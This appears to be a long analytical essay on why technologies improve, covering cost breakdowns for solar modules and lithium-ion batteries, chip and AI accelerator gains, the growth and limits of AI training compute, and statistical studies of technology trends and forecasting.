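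The main sources of gain changed after 2001 partly because old ones slowed and partly because others sped up. Efficiency gains slowed from about 2.3% a year before 2001 to 1.4% a year afterwards, and silicon prices also fell more slowly. But silicon usage, wafer area, yield and plant size all improved faster. The cost of the whole module fell by about 9% a year in the first period and 11% in the second. Growing effort could produce this pattern even if every source had diminishing returns, but the cost equation does not include effort, so it cannot test this explanation.

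An earlier study attributed most of the fall in solar panel costs to two sources. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005), an early version of a paper published in 2006, attributed 43% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants and 30% to higher efficiency. Cheaper silicon contributed 12%, and no other source contributed more than 3%.

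Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Nemet left out materials other than silicon on the grounds that they were orders of magnitude cheaper, whereas Kavlak and colleagues estimate that these materials cost nearly as much as silicon in 1980 and twice as much in 2001. Nemet also assumed that larger plants reduce every cost, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed that they reduce only costs such as labour, electricity and equipment.

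The two studies also use very different data for 1980. In Nemet's data, the typical plant grew 112-fold by 2001, from 125 kilowatts a year to 14 megawatts. In Kavlak and colleagues' data, it grew only 13-fold, because they start from 1 megawatt. Nemet's modules used 28 grams of silicon per watt in 1980, but a silicon cost of $10.88 per watt at $126 per kilogram implies 86 grams. Kavlak and colleagues tested their results by varying most inputs by 20%, far less than this threefold gap. Both studies attribute at least a fifth of the cost decline before 2001 to efficiency, but the finding that plant size mattered little in those years is much less secure.

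### The innovations behind the variables

Each variable in the equation reflects many separate changes. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, listed 81 innovations since 1970 that affected the cost of solar systems, about half of them in modules, in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (2025). They searched the literature for changes to each variable in a cost equation and asked industry experts to check the list. The list isn't exhaustive, and the total depends on what counts as one innovation. For example, growing silicon crystals by pulling them out of molten silicon counts as one entry, although the method involved several distinct improvements.

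Many of the innovations came from other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics, but also metallurgy and petroleum. Solar firms usually had to adapt what they borrowed. To print metal contacts onto cells, they used a technique from makers of electronic circuits, but most existing silver pastes did not suit silicon, so they developed new ones. Anti-reflective coatings already existed for optical instruments, but solar firms had to make them last outdoors. In the 2018 study, the three variables that other industries affected most account for 23% of the fall in module cost, which Kavlak and colleagues treat as a rough upper limit on those industries' contribution.

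The wire saw is a case where the team could estimate the effect of a single innovation. It replaced an older saw for slicing silicon into wafers. Under 1980 conditions, it would have cut the cost of a module from $29 to $24 per watt. About 88% of the saving would have come from using 44% less silicon, and the rest from a 30% increase in the number of modules a plant could make. The same cut in silicon usage would have saved only about 25 cents per watt in 2001, because silicon was much cheaper by then. An innovation's dollar value therefore depends on which others came before it.

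Improving one variable can also worsen another. The first wire saws cut thin wafers slowly, and thinner wafers were harder to handle, which lowered yield. Until the mid-1990s, wire and other supplies cost more than those for the old saw. Engineers had to adjust the wire's speed and tension and the abrasive fluid before the saw delivered its full benefit. A complete accounting would have to track interactions like these for every innovation, which Kavlak and colleagues think is probably impossible with existing data.

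### Lithium-ion batteries

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to batteries. It compared cylindrical cells of one standard size from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The cost per kilowatt-hour of storage fell by a factor of 3.9, from about $810 to $210 in 2018 dollars.

Fitting more charge into each cell contributed 38% of the decline. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the battery's positive electrode, contributed 18%, and lower costs for labour, equipment and other non-material inputs contributed 14%. Using more of the charge that the cathode could hold contributed 9.5%. Cheaper anode materials, electrolyte and separators each contributed about 5% to 7%.

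Storing more energy in a cell lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour in the same way that raising a solar module's efficiency lowers the cost per watt, by spreading every cost over more output. The metal can, terminals and other hardware became only 16% cheaper per cell. But each cell stored about twice as much energy, so hardware cost per kilowatt-hour fell from about $107 to $43. Hardware still rose from 13% to 21% of the cost of a cell, because the cost of most other parts fell faster.

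The gains in batteries look more concentrated than those in solar modules, but this is partly a result of how analysts group the sources of improvement. The 38% for charge density combines 16 variables, including the charge held per gram of electrode material and the thickness of the metal foils. Ziegler and colleagues grouped these variables because they could not separate their effects. The largest single variable accounts for 23%, the same share as efficiency in solar modules over the whole period. Solar efficiency also combines several variables, including a cell's voltage and current.

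In the battery estimates, charge density is the largest contributor to the decline across the plausible range of the input data, accounting for 34% to 43% of it. The contribution of non-material costs is less certain, ranging from 1% to 26%.

The variety of chemistries may explain why batteries improved so quickly. Manufacturers replaced some of the expensive cobalt in cathodes with nickel, manganese or aluminium. They could usually put a new electrode material into an existing design without changing the rest of the cell. Ziegler and colleagues point out that technologies should improve faster when their parts have few links between them, as McNerney and colleagues' search model predicts, but nobody has yet counted the links in a battery.

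Both teams also assigned each change to a broader cause. Research and development accounts for 59% of the savings in solar modules and 54% in batteries. Economies of scale account for 22% and 30%, and learning from routine production for only 7% and 2%. Experience curves can't separate these causes, whereas this method can, but its assignments rest on judgement. For example, Kavlak and colleagues had no data for dividing the savings on other materials in solar modules, so they credited half to research and half to scale. Research remains the largest cause under most alternative assignments, although scale can overtake it in solar modules after 2001.

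### What a breakdown cannot show

A source's share of past savings differs from the savings that would have been lost without it. Efficiency contributed 23% of the savings in solar modules. If efficiency had stayed at 8% while everything else improved as it did, modules would have cost $2.05 per watt in 2012 instead of $1.08, according to the cost equation. They would still have achieved 97% of the dollar savings, but their cost would have fallen 14-fold instead of 27-fold.

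Even that calculation assumes that nothing else would have changed, because the equation describes how the variables determine cost but not how progress in one affects progress in the others. More expensive modules would probably have sold in smaller numbers, so firms might have built smaller plants and gained less from scale. But engineers who could not raise efficiency might have worked harder on finding cheaper materials.

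For 1980 and 2001, Kavlak and colleagues calculated the cost of other materials and the factor p₀ from the total cost and an estimate of the share due to materials. The parts then add up to the total automatically, so a close fit between the equation and actual costs is not evidence that the breakdown is right. The 21% share for other materials shows that they became cheaper, but the equation doesn't explain why.

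Nemet's model explained less than half of the decline in module costs between 1975 and 1979, when they fell by a factor of three. During those years the main customers changed from satellite builders to users on the ground. Satellite modules cost more than twice as much per watt, partly because they had to be compact and last 20 years without maintenance. Nemet calculated that the change of customers could account for about four-fifths of the unexplained decline. Part of the apparent technical progress was therefore a shift to lower-quality modules. Another part may have been lower profit margins, because Nemet used prices in place of costs.

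Researchers chose to study solar modules and lithium-ion batteries because their costs had fallen unusually far, so the two cases can't show how often a technology with many possible sources of improvement fails to improve.

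## Engineering breakdowns of computer chips and AI compute

Computer chips have improved far more than solar panels or batteries, and engineers have broken down the gains since the 1970s. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, calculated that the number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959, a gain of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed it to three sources:

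- Chips became about 20 times larger in area.
- Finer lines made room for about 32 times as many components in the same area.
- Cleverer circuits and devices contributed the remaining factor of about 100, because less of the surface went to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components.

On a log scale, cleverness accounts for 42% of the growth, finer lines for 31% and larger chips for 27%. Moore calculated cleverness as the growth left unexplained by the other two sources, so its share includes any errors in their estimates.

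Moore then estimated how much each source had left. Chips could keep growing as long as factories kept reducing the number of flaws. A larger chip holds more components but is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it (Mollick 2006). If flaws land at random and a chip has one on average, 37% of chips have none, and doubling the area cuts that to 14%. Lines could shrink from 5 micrometres to 1 or less before running into basic physical problems, which would bring at least as large a gain as earlier shrinking had. But the best memory designs already packed components almost as tightly as possible, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four.

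Moore therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by 1980. The breakdown supports this, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. The forecast held up for a long time. In Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future*, the physicist Richard Jones calculates that transistor density was still doubling every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002. Losing the largest source of gains slowed exponential growth but did not end it, as one would expect when gains multiply.

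Smaller features then accounted for most of the increase in transistor counts. In the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor in 1985, the number of transistors on a processor rose 16,000-fold. Smaller features alone would have produced a gain of almost 4,000-fold, which is about 86% of the increase on a log scale.

### Heat and clock speed

For decades, shrinking transistors also made them faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard explained why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. Suppose that every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30% and its voltage falls by 30%. The transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip, and each can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power that a transistor uses to switch is proportional to

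C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, while f rises to about 1.4, so the power halves. Twice as many transistors at half the power produce the same total heat. Each generation of chips could therefore switch about 2.8 times as often in total without running hotter.

If the voltage stays the same, the power per transistor doesn't fall, and heat per unit area doubles with each generation. Real chips were between these two cases. Processors ran at 5 volts until features shrank to 0.6 micrometres. Voltage then fell only about as fast as the square root of feature size, and even more slowly from 0.13 micrometres on. One reason is that transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off.

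Designers added to the heat by raising clock speeds faster than transistor speeds. They did this by splitting the handling of each instruction into more, shorter steps, as on an assembly line. The 80386 used 2 steps, and a late version of the Pentium 4 used more than 30. Clock speed rose about 200-fold between those two processors. By 2005, heat per unit area was more than 32 times that of the 80386, and clock speeds had stalled. Transistors still got faster, but designers used the gain to do more work in each step. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

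To separate manufacturing from design, engineers estimate how fast an old processor would run if a modern factory made it. They multiply its clock speed by the improvement in the speed of a simple logic gate, and they enlarge its on-chip memory so that it doesn't spend a larger share of its time than before waiting for data. By this method, better design and software made processors about 100 times faster between 1985 and 2012. Better manufacturing contributed nearly as much, so each accounts for about half of the total gain on a log scale.

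That split probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because many of the new designs needed the extra transistors that shrinking supplied. Those transistors brought diminishing returns, since a single core's speed rises roughly with the square root of its transistor count. Making a core 10 times faster therefore takes about 100 times as many transistors. Software gains depend heavily on the task. On one standard test, better compilers (the programs that translate code into a chip's instructions) raised scores 18-fold on the same hardware.

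### A thousandfold gain in AI chips

AI chips kept improving quickly after clock speeds stalled, mostly because of changes in design. Bill Dally is chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) compares the peak speed of Nvidia's chips at inference (running a trained model). Peak speed rose from about 4 trillion operations a second for the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100, a thousandfold gain in about ten years. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) adds the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times the speed of the K20X.

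| Source | Gain, K20X to H100 | Log share | Gain, K20X to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip | none | 0% | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Using a quarter of the bits therefore makes the circuit about 16 times smaller. Dally's energy figures show nearly the same ratio. Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2.

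A chip uses a smaller share of its energy on overhead when each instruction does more arithmetic. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. If the instruction only multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third, the arithmetic uses just 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times as large. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. One of them uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic, and Dally puts its overhead at 16% of that.

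These two gains depend on each other, because an instruction's energy is the sum of its overhead and its arithmetic. With simple instructions, even arithmetic that used no energy would have cut the total only from 31.5 to 30 picojoules, or 5%. Narrower numbers save a lot of energy only when complex instructions have removed most of the overhead.

Sparsity means that many of a model's parameters are zero. Developers set two of every four parameters to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that involve them.

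The B200 is five times as fast as the H100, but little of that gain came from better manufacturing, which contributed a factor of only about 1.2. Halving the width of numbers again, to 4 bits, doubled the speed. Joining two of the largest chips that a factory can print doubled it again, but also doubled the amount of silicon. Complex instructions and sparsity contributed no further gain. According to Dally, energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold over the twelve years, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

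Nvidia sells these chips, and the figures are peak speeds under favourable conditions. With 16-bit numbers and no zeros to skip, the H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations a second, about 250 times the K20X figure rather than 1,000 times. Real workloads also spend time waiting for data. Reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much energy as multiplying it.

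Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How much chip designers have left

Number formats can't shrink below one bit, and the returns from shrinking them are already diminishing. Going from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8 each brought a fourfold gain, but going from 8 to 4 brought only a twofold gain. At that rate, the two remaining halvings, to 2 bits and then to 1, would together bring another fourfold gain.

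Accuracy may become the limit first, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 1-bit number only two. Dally suggests spacing the values logarithmically, which cuts the largest rounding error of a 4-bit number from 33% to 9%, and choosing a separate scale for each small group of numbers. These methods make narrow formats more usable, but each number still needs at least one bit.

Complex instructions can provide little further gain. If the overhead is 16% of the useful energy, removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.16. Sparsity could in principle provide more. Skipping three-quarters of the multiplications instead of half would double the gain from sparsity, if models still worked well with that many zeros.

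Progress in manufacturing is slowing as well. New transistor shapes kept density rising through the 2010s, but Jones finds a marked levelling off by the latest process, called "2 nm" (a marketing name that no longer matches any real dimension). The chip industry's 2023 roadmap includes one more doubling of density, in 2031, from stacking one transistor on top of another. After that, it includes more layers but no further shrinking.

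Today's chips use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the minimum allowed by the laws of physics, but approaching that minimum would probably take a different kind of chip. Jones suspects that specialised designs and better packaging will have diminishing returns, whereas Moore's law yielded roughly the same percentage gain each year, though with ever more researchers working on it.

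After a gain of three orders of magnitude in twelve years, Dally expects about another factor of 10 in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement. He expects a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and specialised models.

### The growth of training compute

Developers have increased training compute much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

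The compute for a training run is the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. In an earlier analysis of the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three factors grew.

| Factor | Growth per year | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
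| Length of run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three trends give growth of 3.6-fold a year. This is less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute that Epoch AI found directly, because many models lack data on one or more factors. Utilisation also seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

Faster chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth. An improvement of 1.41 times a year compounds to a factor of 31 in ten years, far below Dally's 1,000. The two figures cover different periods, but another likely reason for the gap is that developers have generally trained models using numbers with more bits than those used for the peak inference figures.

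Compute also equals spending times compute per dollar, so its growth can be divided between those two factors instead. *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. On a log scale, spending accounts for about 76% of that growth. Spending isn't a separate factor in the table because it pays for both the chips and the time. Growth in spending also doesn't sustain itself, because at a given price twice the compute costs twice as much, while each doubling of compute reduces a model's error by less than the last.

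The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A developer who starts a run today is committed to today's chips and algorithms, while one who waits can use better ones. Suppose that efficiency grows at a continuous rate g per year and that the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years before that date, with less efficient technology, so its effective compute is proportional to

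L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. With yearly gains of 3-fold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI, which uses these rates, expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length, to under six months if algorithms improved 6-fold a year.

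Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If they stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

The largest existing data centre could already support a much larger training run than any known one. The largest run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If it ran at 40% of its 16-bit peak for nine months, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 30 times as much. Training compute growing fivefold a year would close that gap in only about two years, and a run that size would leave no chips for serving customers or running experiments.

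### Memory, power and money

After that, growth depends mainly on how many chips the world produces and how many each developer gets. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

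Leading developers' compute has grown faster than this supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow barely faster than the world total.

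Some inputs to chip production are much scarcer than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. AI firms could get several times as many processors by outbidding phone makers, but they cannot get much more memory or packaging until manufacturers build more capacity. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

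Memory was still very scarce in late 2026. TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026) reports that buyers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, get only about half of what they ask for. Micron, one of the three main producers, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, and has already sold 75% of its 2027 output. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix, another of the three, expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. One of SK Hynix's new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't open until that year.

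AI firms can't get much more memory by taking it from other users. They will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, so taking all the rest would increase their supply by a factor of only 1.4. Memory makers also have a reason to expand cautiously. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists later overcapacity among the possible downsides of the current boom.

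Electricity is a slower-moving constraint. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 93 large AI data centres. Their combined capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. These sites will have about 50 gigawatts when complete. At that pace, they would reach 50 gigawatts in less than a year, so the trend can continue only if developers keep adding sites.

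Many new data centres will have trouble connecting to the grid. Planned sites in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can now support, and the IEA expects some never to be built. Transmission works can take three to five times as long as a renewable power plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some companies have installed jet engines on site to generate their own power.

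The largest sites may already be growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Hyperion holds the record then, the record will have doubled about every 11 months since Colossus 2.

Growth in AI compute also depends on whether companies can pay for it. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown 23%. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, spending would be nearly twice cash flow two years later. All five companies are profitable and can raise money elsewhere. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds,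 according to The Decoder. But outside financing depends on investors' confidence that the companies will earn the money back from AI.

The size of the economy also limits how far AI spending can grow. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to about 8% of today's world output, which is hard to imagine unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

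Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays roughly flat until 2030. Growth of 70% a year in spending and 49% a year in performance per dollar multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in computing power sold. If spending were flat, sales of new computing power would grow only 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. The total stock of computing power would still grow, because companies would keep adding chips.

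But analysts have recently underestimated this spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026).

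## Statistics across many technologies

Solar panels, batteries and chips are all success stories, so datasets covering dozens of technologies are better evidence of how common steady improvement is, although most of them also over-represent technologies that did well.

### Steady trends at very different rates

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) examined 28 technological domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. A domain is a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, such as wind turbines or magnetic data storage. For each domain, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance over time, which means assuming that performance improves by the same percentage every year. In all 28, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation.

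The table shows some of the rates listed in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) and how long a tenfold gain would take at each rate with continuous compounding.

| Domain | Improvement per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 74 |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 40 |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 24 |
| Aircraft | 12.2% | 19 |
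| Computer processors | 36.3% | 6 |
| MRI scanners | 47.5% | 5 |
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 3.5 |

Both trends are exponential, but after 30 years at these rates, electric motors would be about 2.5 times better and optical data transmission about 300 million times better.

A close fit to a straight line is weaker evidence of a steady trend than it seems. Suppose a technology improves at a constant rate for 15 years and then doesn't improve for another 15. A straight line through all 30 years accounts for 80% of the variation. If the rate instead halves after 15 years, the line accounts for 97%.

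### Forecasting from past data

A stricter test is to hide the later data, forecast them from the earlier data, and measure the error. Nagy and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They compared six formulas, fitting each to the data before a given year and using it to forecast every later year.

The experience curve, which predicts cost from cumulative production, gave the most accurate forecasts, and a simple exponential trend in time was nearly as accurate. According to error curves fitted by Nagy and colleagues, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. The choice of formula made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that used both time and cumulative production fitted past data well but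 forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two leading formulas also tend to fail together. Lafond and colleagues found that when an exponential trend is far too optimistic about a technology, the experience curve is usually too optimistic by a similar amount. Adding production data, as the experience curve does, therefore rarely corrects a bad forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

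τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that compounds. With five years of data, a forecast 20 years ahead has a squared error of 100, in units of one year's squared shock, with 20 from new shocks and 80 from misjudging the trend. With 16 years of data, the total falls to 45.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from five years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because a year of fast improvement tended to be followed by another. Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, which made them harder to forecast.

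The best evidence that trends persist is that forecasts kept getting better as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window for which there were enough technologies. If trends often changed direction, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies tended to improve somewhat more slowly than forecast, although few had enough data to test this. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, reports that in a 2021 comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies, every method tended to predict smaller cost reductions than actually occurred.

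Even when a trend persists, the range of possible outcomes is wide. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost was falling by about 10% a year. Their median forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents per watt, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

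### The research effort behind steady trends

Unlike these tests, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much work each gain took. It defines research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

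A plot of chip density doesn't show the fall in research productivity, because the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for it. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the period the data cover, it rose about 3-million-fold. Assuming that research productivity depends only on the density already reached, density would have risen only about 1,100-fold if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, and by 2014 each doubling would have taken nearly eight years instead of two.

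Even so, chip research was unusually productive. Density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. Returns diminished in the sense that the percentage gain per researcher fell, but the number of transistors that each researcher's work added to a chip rose more than 100,000-fold.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crops and medicine. One version of their calculation assumes that researchers' wages rose faster, which reduces the estimated growth in research effort and therefore the estimated fall in productivity. Even then, research productivity halved every 12 years in chips and every 27 years in the development of new drugs. In corn it halved every 8 to 13 years, depending on how broadly they counted the research. It also fell in soybeans and wheat. In cotton it fell by one measure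 and rose by another.

Corn yields grow slowly, so the decline in research productivity for corn came with much less progress than the decline for chips. Research productivity fell by 3.8% to 6.4% for each 1% rise in corn yields, compared with about 0.2% for each 1% rise in chip density. A technology can therefore have a steady trend, rapidly growing research effort and fairly mild diminishing returns at the same time.

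Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticize Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity because it compares each year's growth with the number of researchers in that same year. Agricultural research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth for many years and gradually loses its value.

The delay alone can't explain the decline. If research effort grows at a steady rate and always pays off 20 years later, counting the researchers from 20 years earlier raises measured productivity by the same factor in every year, so productivity still falls just as fast. The loss of old knowledge is a stronger objection. For example, if a growing share of crop research goes into replacing seeds that pests have adapted to, yield gains per researcher can fall even though each researcher discovers as much as before. But raising yields would still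 take more researchers.

Another objection is that ideas may be as easy to find as ever. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of patenting by US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity stayed fairly steady. This seriously challenges the view that the whole economy is running short of ideas. It is weaker evidence about chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured a physical quantity. Researchers can each produce as many patents as ever even if every doubling of chip density takes more patents than the last.

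### Technologies that stalled or became dearer

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Their finding that trends persist therefore applies to technologies already known to have improved.

Chips are unusual among the 66 technologies on the full list. Transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing became at least 30% cheaper each year. None of the other 61 became more than about 11% cheaper a year. The median decline was about 6%, and at that rate a tenfold fall in cost takes nearly 40 years.

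About two-thirds of the 66 technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of those data series come from a book published in 1972, so they can't show whether progress slowed after that.

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a technology that got worse by this measure. The cost of electricity from new US plants rose two- to threefold over several decades, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. For decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Part of the cost increase paid for safer plants, so cost alone overstates how much the technology got worse.

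The cost of fuel limits how cheap coal power can get. The cost of building plants fell sharply until about 1980, but the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Fuel is about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so even if everything else were free, the electricity would be only 2.5 times cheaper. Plants already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, which leaves little room to save fuel.

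Whether a technology has stalled can depend on the measure. Barry and colleagues report that US corn yields more than quintupled between 1940 and 2015, but Farmer and Lafond dropped corn, along with 12 other technologies, because its price showed no clear decline. Airliners cruise no faster than the jets of the 1960s, but Magee and colleagues, who don't measure aircraft by speed alone, found that aircraft still improved by 12% a year.

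The 28 domains probably also lean towards fast-improving technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates rates for 1,757 domains, which together contain 97% of US patents. The estimates are based on the position of each domain's patents in the citation network, a measure that had predicted the rates of 30 domains with known performance. More than 60% of the 1,757 domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to ITIF (2020), a US think tank. Of the 28 measured domains, 10 (36%) are that slow.

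These estimates can't show that all 1,757 domains improve steadily, because the method assumes that they do. The extremes are also uncertain. The fastest estimate, 228.8% a year for a type of network software, is far above any rate in the 28 measured domains.

Long plateaus are common in some kinds of data. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collected 11 series, partly from the research group's investigation of sudden jumps in technology. It identified by eye 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. The fuel efficiency of US farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not started improving again by 1970, when the data end. The land speed record stalled three times, for 12, 24 and 27 years.

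Short plateaus are consistent with a steady underlying trend. Given the trend and shocks that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules, the chance that costs will be no lower after five years is about one in eight. After 21 years, it is about 1%. The longer plateaus therefore look like real breaks in the trend.

Several of the 11 series track records, such as the tallest structure or the longest bridge, and a record stands until somebody pays to break it. AI Impacts lists other possible causes, including physical limits, wars, regulation, price changes, and basic designs with little room left for improvement.

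Lasers are the most striking exception to the idea that very large gains need many sources. They raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19 years. A single invention made the whole gain possible, but because the gain took years to arrive, later improvements to lasers probably contributed much of it. A long stall is to be expected when a technology depends on one S-curve at a time.

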